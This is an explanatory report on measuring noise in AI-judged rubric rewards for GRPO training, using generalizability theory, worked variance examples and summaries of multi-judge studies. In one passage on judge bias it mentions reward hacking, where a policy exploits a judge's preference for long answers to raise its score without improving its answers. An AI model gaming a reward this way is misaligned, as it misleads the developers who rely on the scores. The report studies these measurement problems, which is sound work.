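# Decomposing noise in AI-judged rewards with generalizability theory

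## How AI judges produce training rewards, and where noise enters

An AI-judged reward is a score that one language model gives to an answer from another model that is being trained. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces answers, the answers are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can score an answer by comparing it with a known result or running tests. Medical advice and essays can't be checked this way, so developers increasingly have a second language model, the judge, score them using a rubric, which is a list of written criteria that a good answer should meet.

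AI judges make errors, and those errors enter the training rewards. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that dates from the 1960s, splits the variation in a set of scores into real differences between the things scored and several kinds of error. Researchers can then use these results to predict how much a change in the scoring, such as a second judge or a longer rubric, would reduce the error.

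### From verdicts to a reward

Language model researchers borrowed rubrics from schools. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

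Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built a training method on the yes-or-no kind and gave it its name. The model in training, or policy, receives a task prompt, such as a clinical question, and writes an answer, or rollout. The judge goes through the K criteria of the rubric for that task prompt and returns a verdict on each one: 1 if the rollout meets the criterion, 0 if it does not. Every criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

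r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here w is a criterion's weight and v is the verdict on it. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

In their experiments the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, at an average of 7.5 criteria per question. They labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (They phrased pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.)

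One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric has two Essential criteria (apply the formula, recommend about 150), three Important ones (explain why the correction is partial, show the steps, use the patient's data), and an Optional one (interpret the base deficit, a blood value). It also has a Pitfall, which is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. With the training weights, these add up to 5.3 points. An answer that does everything except interpret the base deficit earns 5.0 of the 5.3 points, a reward of 0.94.

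Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the arithmetic. The judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, weighs the criteria itself, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. This version did best overall. It beat a judge with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

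Separate verdicts are still useful for studying noise because they show which criterion an error came from. They can also make the total score less noisy. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in the weighted sum, but that systematic or correlated errors do not. This caveat matters for their own set-up, where one judge call returns the scores for all the criteria, so a judge that misreads the answer can get several criteria wrong at once.

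### From rewards to advantages

The policy never learns from a reward in isolation. Most of the work described here uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of n rollouts for the same task prompt, and the judge scores them all. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's spread:

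advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, Bhattarai and colleagues used 32, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. The example below uses four, which is enough to show the arithmetic. The answers are invented, but the rubric is the one for the acidosis question.

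| Rollout | Points (of 5.3) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after one wrong verdict on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything except the base deficit | 5.0 | 0.94 | +1.61 | +1.58 |
| B: correct calculation and the 150 dose, no reasons or warning | 3.4 | 0.64 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| C: correct calculation, then recommends all 780 | 2.4 | 0.45 | −0.93 | −1.20 |
| D: the 150 dose with reasons and a warning, no calculation | 2.6 | 0.49 | −0.73 | −0.24 |

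The mean reward is 0.632 and the standard deviation 0.193, so A's advantage is (0.943 − 0.632) / 0.193, or 1.61. The standard deviation here divides the sum of squared deviations by n, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by n − 1 would shrink all four advantages by about 13%. Implementations usually also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

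The last column shows the effect of a single judging error. Suppose the judge wrongly gives D the 0.7 points for using the patient's data. D's advantage rises, but B's changes sign. Training would now push the policy slightly away from B, even though the judge made no mistake about B.

Judge errors distort advantages even more when the answers in a group are equally good. If all four rollouts deserved the same reward and the judge wrongly credited one of them with meeting an extra criterion, that rollout would get an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58. The criterion's weight would make no difference, because the standard deviation is proportional to the error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in general, dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to questions on which the rewards vary little.

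If the judge scores every rollout in a group 0.1 too low, the group's mean also falls by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. So only errors that differ between rollouts in the same group affect the policy.

### Four sources of noise

Such errors can enter through the choice of judge. Two language models can disagree about whether an answer "explains" something, just as two driving examiners can disagree about whether a driver should pass after watching the same drive. Developers use different judges. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Bhattarai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, and *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing rubrics automatically, trained a policy with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge.

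The choice of criteria is another source of noise. Whoever writes a rubric picks seven or eight criteria from many reasonable ones, and a different selection could rank the rollouts differently, just as a pupil's history grade can depend on whether the exam covers the one chapter they skipped. Some criteria are also harder to check than others. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that judges can struggle to verify mechanical constraints even when the rubric states them correctly, and its judge runs Python code to check them.

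The wording of the judge instruction, the text that tells the judge how to score, is another source of noise. A restaurant that asks "Was the service good?" will get different answers from one that asks "Did anything about the service bother you?" *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on model ratings of language learners' writing, gives a rule for what counts as only a change of wording. The order of the scale's descriptions, the role assigned to the judge and the requested output format may all vary, but an instruction that adds a criterion is a different measuring instrument.

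The last source of noise is the occasion on which the judge grades. A teacher who marks the same essay twice, having forgotten the first grade, may give it a different one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can also return different verdicts on identical input. Bhattarai and colleagues ran their judge at a low temperature setting, which reduces this randomness. They also gave a reward of zero whenever the software could not parse the judge's reply, so a good answer could receive no reward because of a formatting error in that reply.

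Of the four, the occasion is the easiest to test, but the results can be misleading. In Kishore's simulated data, with three models, four wordings and five repeats, repeats of the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement). The reliability of a single rating was 0.74 when the choice of model and wording was also counted as possible error. The repeats agreed so well partly because each combination's errors recurred across its repeats.

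The word "prompt" has two meanings in this literature. Gunjal and colleagues use it for the question given to the policy, while in Kishore's title it means a wording of the rating instruction. Bhattarai and colleagues use it both ways, writing of 64 prompts per training step and of a "judge prompt". This report calls the question a "task prompt" and the phrasing of the rating instruction a "wording". A new task prompt starts a new group with its own rubric, and GRPO never compares rewards across groups. A new wording leaves the task and the answers unchanged, so it can only change how the judge scores them.

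### Noise, bias and validity

Noise is error that changes from one measurement to the next, so averaging over more measurements reduces it. Bias repeats in the same direction, so it remains after averaging over more of the same measurements. The same error can be either noise or bias, depending on what the developer repeats. Suppose GPT-4o-mini favours long answers. If a developer calls it five times per answer and averages the scores, this preference is a bias and remains in the average, but if the developer averages scores from five different judges, the effect mostly averages out unless the other judges share the preference.

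Kishore's simulation covers that last case. All the simulated models favoured longer responses, unlike the simulated human raters. Even so, the average of the models' ratings correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual tests of agreement. Only a direct check of scores against length exposed the preference. Relative to the humans, the models gave 0.23 points more, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of extra length. If anything, the bias raised the reliability figures, because a preference common to all judges looks like a real difference between answers. Since Kishore built the bias in, the simulation can't show how common such biases are, but it does show that a high reliability coefficient is no evidence against them.

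For training, a bias of this kind is probably worse than noise of the same size. Each group contains both long and short answers, so the preference does not cancel the way uniform harshness does. It also pushes the policy in the same direction at every step, which can lead to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without improving its answers. The usual evaluation may miss the bias too. Gunjal and colleagues and *Rubricon* each used the same judge model for training and for scoring the finished policy on medical conversations, so any bias in the judge could raise both the training reward and the evaluation score. This is less of a concern for the gain that Gunjal and colleagues report on multiple-choice questions.

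Measurement specialists draw a related distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent scores are when the measurement is repeated under other acceptable conditions, and validity is whether they capture what they are supposed to capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings jump about at random is useless, so the chapter treats reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

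Rollout C, for example, recommends giving the patient the full 780 milliequivalents, which the reference answer warns against, yet it scores 0.45 even if every verdict is correct. Even if a hundred judges agreed on that score, a study of noise could not show whether such an answer deserves nearly half the credit, because that is a question about the rubric's validity.

### Generalizability theory

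Classical test theory, the older framework for reliability, treats every score as a true score plus a single random error. It can show that scores are unreliable, but it does not separate the causes. In *Theory of Generalizability*, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) instead treated an observed score as one draw from a universe of possible observations. Reliability then depends on how well one can generalize from that draw to the universe.

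Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, names Ronald Fisher and Cyril Burt among the earlier influences on generalizability theory and dates its essentials to technical reports from 1960 and 1961. According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers associate the theory's beginning with a 1972 book, which Lee Cronbach wrote with Harinder Nanda and two others. Cronbach is better known for coefficient alpha, a single-number index of reliability that is still widely used. In notes published as Cronbach (2004), he doubted that alpha was the best way to judge an instrument's reliability and treated it as part of the larger system of generalizability theory.

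In generalizability theory, a facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different without making the score less acceptable. The facets of a rubric reward are judge, criterion, wording and occasion. The universe score is the average score an answer would get over all acceptable conditions. Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in *Generalizability Theory* that it replaces the "true score" because different users may want to generalize to different universes, or sets of conditions. A developer who will only use GPT-4o-mini needs a score that stays consistent across wordings and repeats of that one judge. Someone who wants to know how any competent judge would score the answer must generalize to a wider universe, and the same data will give a lower reliability.

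A generalizability study (G-study) first varies the facets systematically and estimates how much of the variation in scores each one causes. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of untested designs.

Shavelson and Webb describe a study of twenty disaster survivors in which two interviewers questioned each survivor independently and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Inconsistency between interviewers about which survivors were more anxious added 1.82, while the same kind of inconsistency between raters added only 0.27. Reliability was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. The same estimates imply that adding only a second interviewer would raise it to about 0.48, and adding only a second rater to about 0.40. A single combined error term would not have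 shown this difference. The estimates are rough, though, and Shavelson and Webb call such estimates the theory's Achilles heel because they are unstable at ordinary sample sizes.

An investigator first has to decide what the scores should tell apart, which is called the object of measurement. It was people in the survivor study and whole AI models in the Stanford chapter. Under GRPO it is the rollout within its task prompt, because the advantage depends only on how the scores of rollouts for the same prompt differ. This makes the judge's job harder than on a leaderboard. A benchmark compares models that may differ a good deal, and it averages over hundreds of questions. In training, the judge has to rank a handful of answers that one policy wrote to one question, and those answers may be very similar. A judge can therefore be reliable enough to rank models and still add a lot of noise to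 a reward, so a formal variance model of the reward has to start from differences among answers to the same prompt.

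## The variance model for a rubric reward

Suppose the policy has written several rollouts for one task prompt. Several judges each score every rollout on every criterion, which measurement specialists call a crossed design. Each judge also makes every judgment more than once, in separate calls. This much scoring would be too expensive throughout training, but a developer can run such a study once, on a sample of rollouts, to find out where the noise comes from.

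### The terms of the model

Write p for the rollout (the letter stands for "person" in educational measurement), c for the criterion and j for the judge. The model splits each verdict (1 or 0) into a sum:

verdict = μ + p + c + j + pc + pj + cj + pcj + e

The examples here come from the acidosis question and its rollouts A to D.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average verdict for the task prompt | Low if the question is hard for the policy |
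| p | Overall quality of a rollout | A meets almost every criterion |
| c | How easy a criterion is to meet | No rollout interprets the base deficit |
| j | A judge's general leniency | One judge passes 70% of verdicts, another 60% |
| pc | A rollout's particular strengths and weaknesses | D gives the warning but skips the calculation |
| pj | A judge's preference for a rollout, on all criteria | A judge that favours long answers overrates A |
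| cj | A judge's strictness on one criterion | One judge accepts "to be safe" as an explanation |
| pcj | A judge's stable quirk about one criterion in one rollout | One judge always credits D with using the patient's data |
| e | Whatever changes between identical calls | The same judge passes B on one call and fails it on the next |

Every term except μ has a variance component, written σ²(p), σ²(pc) and so on. Each of these terms is a deviation from an average, and Brennan shows that such terms are uncorrelated if the conditions are a random sample. Their variances therefore add up, whether or not the scores are normally distributed.

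The pc term is not judge error, because D does warn about overcorrection and does skip the calculation, so a flawless judge would record the same pattern. Whether σ²(pc) should count as error depends on what the rubric is for.

For a yes-no verdict that a judge returns as "met" with probability P, the residual e has variance P(1 − P) between calls, as Stanford AIMS Lab derives for graded benchmark answers. The variance is 0.25 if the judge is equally likely to return either verdict and 0.09 if it gives the same verdict nine times out of ten.

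The model has no separate term for occasion, because the second call about rollout A and the second call about rollout B share only their number. All variation between calls therefore goes into e. But if all the first calls went to one version of a hosted model and all the second calls went to its successor, the developer should treat the two versions as two judges.

Adding wording as a further facet, q, roughly doubles the list. The new terms are q itself (some wordings produce higher scores overall), pq (a wording raises the scores of certain rollouts more than others), cq, jq and four higher interactions. One of these, pjq, is present when a change of wording raises one judge's scores for a particular rollout but not the other judges' scores.

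### What the group mean removes

The reward averages a rollout's verdicts over K criteria, J judges and M calls. If the same judges score A and B on the same criteria, both rewards contain the same μ, the same average c, the same average j and the same average cj. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which contains them too, so they disappear whatever their size:

reward − group mean = (p + pc + pj + pcj + e) − (group average of the same five terms)

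In this line, pc and the other interactions stand for their averages over the K criteria. Task difficulty, judge severity and criterion difficulty have cancelled. In the model with wording, q, cq, jq and cjq cancel as well. Only the rollout's quality, the interactions that involve the rollout, and the residual remain.

In generalizability theory, the remaining terms other than p make up the relative error. Brennan defines this error using deviations from the population mean, whereas GRPO uses the mean of a small group of n rollouts that includes the rollout itself. Using the group mean multiplies the expected variance of each of the five terms by 1 − 1/n, so the ratio of signal to error stays the same. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change the ratio within a group either.

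The first of two requirements for the cancellation is that all rollouts in a group get the same judges, criteria and wordings. If a developer sends each rollout to whichever of three judge models is free, a harsh judge lowers the scores of only some rollouts, and its severity becomes noise in the advantages. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives the general rule that when each person gets a different set of measurement conditions, the error that shifts scores up and down counts in full, even for rankings.

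The other condition is that severity is the same for every rollout. This often doesn't hold exactly for yes-no verdicts, because a stricter judge changes its verdict only on borderline cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that severity can also vary with quality in essay scoring. On two of four English essay sets, all eleven judges were relatively harsher on the better essays, but a third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. If judges differ in these tendencies, the difference is part of pj or pcj, and subtracting the group mean does not remove it.

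### Two reliability coefficients

Averaging reduces each error term according to how many independent draws of it enter the reward. There are J draws of pj, K of pc, K × J of pcj and K × J × M of e, so the relative error variance is

σ²(δ) = σ²(pj)/J + σ²(pc)/K + σ²(pcj)/(KJ) + σ²(e)/(KJM)

Now imagine that a second, independent panel scores the same rollouts, with its own judges and its own criteria. The rewards from the two panels have only p in common, so their covariance across rollouts is σ²(p). Each set of rewards has variance σ²(p) + σ²(δ). The correlation between the panels is therefore approximately

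Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

This is the generalizability coefficient. Brennan shows that it is also roughly the squared correlation between the observed scores and the universe scores.

The dependability coefficient also counts the terms that shift all the rollouts together:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(c)/K + σ²(j)/J + σ²(cj)/(KJ)

Φ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))

GRPO subtracts exactly these three extra terms, so Eρ² is the relevant coefficient for it. Φ would matter to a developer who keeps only answers with a reward above, say, 0.8, because a harsh judge would reject more answers. Working out how much the noise at a given Eρ² distorts the advantages requires the theory of training with noisy rewards.

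### A worked example

Suppose that, for single verdicts on one task prompt, σ²(p) is 0.040, σ²(pj) is 0.010, σ²(pc) is 0.060, σ²(pcj) is 0.030 and σ²(e) is 0.060. These values are invented, but they are possible for yes-no verdicts, whose total variance can't exceed 0.25. They add up to 0.20, which leaves at most 0.05 for the criterion and judge terms that cancel. A judge that gave its usual verdict about 94% of the time would produce the residual of 0.060.

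With eight criteria, one judge and one call per verdict, the relative error variance is

0.010 + 0.060/8 + 0.030/8 + 0.060/8 = 0.02875

and Eρ² is 0.040 / 0.06875, or 0.58. If the criterion component were 0.030 and the judge and criterion×judge components 0.005 each, Φ would be 0.51.

This design requires eight verdicts per rollout. A developer who can collect 24 could use three judges, write three times as many criteria, or run the same judge three times.

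| Design | pj | pc | pcj | e | Total error | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 8 criteria, 1 call | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 | 0.0288 | 0.58 |
| 3 judges, 8 criteria, 1 call | 0.0033 | 0.0075 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0146 | 0.73 |
| 1 judge, 24 criteria, 1 call | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0163 | 0.71 |
| 1 judge, 8 criteria, 3 calls | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0038 | 0.0025 | 0.0238 | 0.63 |

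Repeats help least because they reduce only the residual. Even an unlimited number of them would leave Eρ² at 0.65. Extra judges reduce everything except pc, and extra criteria reduce everything except pj, so which helps more depends on the sizes of the variance components. Here, extra judges are slightly better. If σ²(pj) were below 0.0075, using 24 criteria would be better, assuming the rubric's writer could think of 24 as good as the first eight.

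The coefficient makes these gains look smaller than they are. Using three judges cuts the error variance almost in half, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.4 to 2.7. Brennan recommends using this ratio alongside Eρ² because equal increases in the coefficient require different increases in the number of items. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, and going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

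A developer can also reduce error without collecting more verdicts by using a different judge for each criterion. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) compares one automated scorer for all of a test's tasks with a different rater for each task, and finds that the single scorer gives lower reliability. Any bias it has for or against a particular person affects every task, whereas the biases of different raters partly average out. In the rubric example, assigning each of the eight criteria to its own judge for all rollouts would raise Eρ² from 0.58 to 0.67, still with eight verdicts per rollout.

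So far all criteria have had equal weight. If the weights differ but the variance components are similar for every criterion, an effective number of criteria, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), replaces K. The acidosis rubric has seven criteria with weights from 0.3 to 1.0, which average out noise about as well as 6.4 equally weighted criteria.

### Random and fixed criteria

The figure of 0.58 is calculated by treating the eight criteria as a random sample of all the criteria someone could reasonably have written. A rollout that happens to be strong on those eight then gets a higher reward than it deserves, and the formula counts the excess as error.

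A developer might instead regard the rubric as the whole target. The criteria are then a fixed facet, and there is no wider domain to misjudge. A rollout's strengths on these eight criteria are part of what the developer wants to reward, so σ²(pc)/K moves from the error to the signal:

Eρ² (fixed criteria) = (0.040 + 0.0075) / 0.06875 = 0.69

The denominator and the rewards stay the same, and only the claim becomes narrower. The judge facet works the same way. If the developer cares only about this judge's opinion, σ²(pj) becomes signal, and Eρ² is 0.73 with random criteria. If both judge and criteria are fixed, only the residual is error, and the coefficient is 0.89. At least one facet has to stay random, or there is no error left to study.

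Writing assessment also requires a choice between treating the scales as fixed and treating them as a sample of possible scales. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang analyse 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren, which two raters scored on eight scales, from spelling to audience awareness. One reason to treat the scales as fixed is that any repeat of the assessment would use the same eight. Another is that a text may have only a limited number of aspects that a rater can tell apart. But specialists in second-language learning might have designed different scales, with more on grammar, and if the aim is to measure writing in general, the eight scales look more like a sample.

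Whether to treat criteria as fixed or random depends on the rubric. If a hospital requires every reply to meet the same five safety rules, the criteria should be treated as fixed, because those rules are the target. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues look more like samples, since a different model would probably have written other criteria. For such rubrics, the random figure is safer to report, with the fixed figure beside it. The difference between 0.69 (fixed) and 0.58 (random) is the reliability lost because the rubric covers only part of what matters. Improving the judge cannot recover that loss. With these components, even a perfect judge would reach only 0.84 with eight random criteria.

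A rubric can also mix the two kinds, with a few mandatory criteria and several illustrative ones. The multivariate version of the theory, which Huebner and colleagues also demonstrate, is better suited to a fixed set of criteria with different weights. It estimates each criterion's variances and the covariances between criteria, then combines them using the weights. It also gives the correlations between criteria, corrected for unreliability. A very high correlation suggests that two criteria measure nearly the same thing.

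If the developer reuses the same rubric each time a task prompt recurs, the rubric has the same gaps each time. Repeating the prompt during training therefore does not average out the error from the criteria, even though the variance model treats them as random.

### What each design can identify

Most training runs use one judge, one wording and one call, so their logs can't separate most of the terms in the model, even with many verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains that errors a single judge repeats throughout one response look like a property of the response (pj merges with p), errors it repeats on one criterion look like a property of the criterion (cj merges with c), and the rest become part of the residual (pcj merges with pc).

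| Design | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|
| One judge, several calls | pj from p; pcj from pc |
| Several judges, one call | pcj from e |
| One judge, one call | pj from p; pc, pcj and e from one another |
| One wording, any number of judges | pq from p; pjq from pj; and so on |
| One overall rating instead of verdicts | pc from p; pcj from pj |

Merging pj with p does the most harm because it counts error as signal. In the invented example, analyzing one judge's verdicts would give a rollout component of 0.050 instead of 0.040, and a reliability of 0.73. For a developer who wants to know how any competent judge would rank the rollouts, the correct reliability is 0.58. Brennan calls this "the problem of one". A facet with only one condition is hidden in the data, so the analysis understates the error and overstates the coefficient.

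Removing this inflation requires a study with at least two conditions of every facet that the developer wants to generalize over. More data with only one condition does not help. For example, if a developer repeated the analysis with ten judges, one at a time, and averaged the ten coefficients, the average would still be inflated because each coefficient is. Brennan notes that a small auxiliary study can be enough for an approximate answer, so a developer can train with one judge and have a second judge score a few hundred of the rollouts.

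A single call per verdict causes a milder problem. It doesn't reveal whether a judge that wrongly credits D with using the patient's data would do so on every call or did so by chance. With several judges and one call each, the example's 0.030 for pcj and 0.060 for e would appear as a single component of 0.090. Combining them doesn't affect forecasts for more judges or more criteria, which divide both parts by the same number, but it does affect the forecast for repeated calls. Three calls would raise Eρ² from 0.58 to 0.65 if all of the 0.090 were chance, and leave it unchanged if all of it were stable. In the example, three calls would actually raise it to 0.63, but only a study with repeated calls could find this.

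### One call for the whole rubric

The calculations so far assume a separate call for each criterion, so that chance errors on different criteria are independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, distinguish this per-criterion judging from whole-rubric judging, in which the judge reads all the criteria at once and returns a verdict on each. They use per-criterion judging as their main method because of halo effects, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences the scores for its separate qualities. Psychologists have documented halo effects in human raters since 1920, and later studies found related effects in language models.

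With a single call for the whole rubric, the residual has two parts. One part differs from criterion to criterion. The other, such as a misreading of the answer, is common to the whole call. Averaging over K criteria shrinks only the first:

error from calls = σ²(shared)/(JM) + σ²(separate)/(KJM)

Suppose that 0.020 of the example's residual of 0.060 is shared. Each verdict is as noisy as before, but with one judge and eight random criteria, Eρ² drops from 0.58 to 0.46. Doubling the rubric to 16 criteria would raise it only to 0.51, compared with 0.67 with separate calls. Repeats become more useful because they are now the cheapest way to reduce the shared part. Three calls raise Eρ² from 0.46 to 0.57.

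The usual single-judge analysis would count the shared error as signal, because the error affects all of a rollout's verdicts and so looks like a difference in quality between rollouts. It would estimate the signal at 0.070 instead of 0.040 and the reliability at 0.81. A stronger halo would raise the reliability estimate further.

There is some evidence that scoring each competency in a separate call reduces halo. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores on different competencies after the statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Six inexpensive judges scored five competencies, first in one call and then in separate calls. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Sunkavalli added this test after the main study and labels it exploratory. Separate calls can't remove a judge's stable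 preference for a rollout, pj, because it is present in every call.

### Estimating the components

The oldest method of estimation is the analysis of variance (ANOVA). The verdicts on the four acidosis rollouts, with one judge and one call per verdict, are enough to illustrate it.

| Rollout | Formula | 150 dose | Why partial | Steps | Patient's data | Base deficit | Warning | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
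| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

ANOVA first computes a mean square for rollouts, which is K times the variance of the row averages. Here it is 0.286. It then computes a mean square for what remains in each cell after subtracting the row and column effects, which is 0.230. The second figure estimates the merged variance of pc and e. The first estimates that same variance plus K times σ²(p), because row averages would differ somewhat even if all the rollouts were equally good. Solving for σ²(p) gives

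(0.286 − 0.230) / 7 = 0.008

If the criteria are treated as random and weighted equally, this implies an Eρ² of only 0.19, even though every verdict in the table is correct. The "error" arises because D is strong exactly where B and C are weak, so a rubric with more questions about the calculation would rank the four differently. If the criteria were treated as fixed, there would be no error.

If the judge overlooks A's warning, the two mean squares become 0.131 and 0.242, and the estimate of σ²(p) becomes −0.016. Although a variance can't be negative, its estimate can be when both the true variance and the sample are small. According to the NCME slides, analysts often set such estimates to zero before they forecast other designs, and a larger sample may solve the problem. One wrong verdict out of 28 was enough to make the estimate negative here, so four rollouts for one task prompt are too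 few.

A developer would therefore pool many task prompts, each with its own rollouts and rubric but all scored by the same judges. Sunkavalli's main data have nearly this structure, with 977 Portuguese essays on eight topics, twelve judges and three repeats of every score. The pooled model needs a term for the task prompt, since otherwise the difference between easy and hard questions would inflate σ²(p). When the estimate combines many small groups, it is better to average the mean squares across groups before solving for the variance components. Setting each group's negative estimates to zero before averaging would bias the average upwards, because it would raise the low values and leave the high ones unchanged.

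The alternative to ANOVA is a mixed model, which treats every term as a random draw. The standard way to fit it is restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the variances that best explain the data. When no verdicts are missing, the two approaches usually agree, and in Kishore's simulation they gave the same values to three decimals. Mixed models work better when verdicts are missing, for example because the software could not parse a reply. Deleting 3% of Kishore's ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. The usual software does not allow negative variances, so a component that ANOVA would estimate as negative comes out as zero.

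Some mixed models work on the log-odds of a "met" verdict, which in principle suits yes-no data better. But their variance components are on a different scale from the reward, and components on the reward's scale are more convenient for forecasting the noise in an average of 0s and 1s.

Neither method can make up for having few judges. With three simulated models, Kishore estimated the variance in judge severity at 0.08, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 4.14. The interval for the response×judge component was much narrower, 0.13 to 0.19, because it was based on 120 responses for each model. This component is the one that matters for GRPO, where severity cancels but the interaction does not. However, the narrow interval assumes that other judges would be about as idiosyncratic as these three, and three judges are too few to test that assumption well.

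## Studies that vary judge, wording and settings together

The worked example used invented variance components. Real estimates come from studies in which several language models score the same answers under different conditions. Most of these studies use benchmarks or student essays, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to training rewards.

### Safety verdicts from three judges

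*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) varied the judge, wording, temperature and occasion in one experiment. Four chatbots each answered 36 task prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Three prompts came from each of 12 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a task prompt with one answer. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified every item as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

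The interaction between item and judge was the largest component, at 43.9% of the total variance. Chance variation between identical calls contributed about 28%, and differences between the items' average scores about 18%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges rated nearly the same number of answers safe but disagreed about which ones. Leaving out any one judge kept the interaction between 33% and 45%, so no single judge accounted for it. The figure for wording is probably too low, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they may resemble one another more than instructions from different people would.

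The three judges differed in ability, which could have explained their disagreement. Messing therefore had three sets of three judges score the same 24 items. The interaction made up 23.8% of the variance for the original judges, 28.3% for three open-weight models, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Using only strong judges didn't remove the disagreement. It is less certain that strong judges disagree more, because a few disputed answers out of 24 could account for the difference.

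The size of the interaction also depends on the statistical model. Messing's main analysis treats verdicts as the numbers 0 and 1. A logistic model, which works on log-odds, raises the interaction from 44% to 87% because 94% of the verdicts were "safe". If one judge passes an answer 98% of the time and another passes it 99.99% of the time, they almost never disagree, but their log-odds are 3.9 and 9.2, which is a large difference on that scale. For a reward that averages 0s and 1s, 44% is the relevant figure. The interaction is the largest component in both analyses, but Messing warns against applying either percentage to data with a different share of safe answers.

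Messing then forecast the standard error of the benchmark's average safety rate for 360 designs. Compared with one judge, one wording and one call per item, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment would cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another 3%. Starting from the full experiment, doubling the number of items would reduce the error variance by 38.7%, while five more repeats would reduce it by less than 0.1%. Keeping only one judge would increase the error variance by 106%.

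### Other scales and a human check

The same three judges also scored 150 political responses by chatbots. When they rated how conservative each response was, from 1 to 5, differences between responses made up 72.4% of the variance and the item×judge interaction 12.8%. When they compared responses in pairs, chance rose to 31.4% of the variance, the interaction to 29.7%, and the judges' overall tendencies to 20.7%. Claude Haiku chose the response labelled A in 5% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the settings, and Gemini chose it in 55% to 71%. Keeping a single judge would raise the error variance by 23% with ratings and by 101% with pairs. The two formats differed in more than the scale, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

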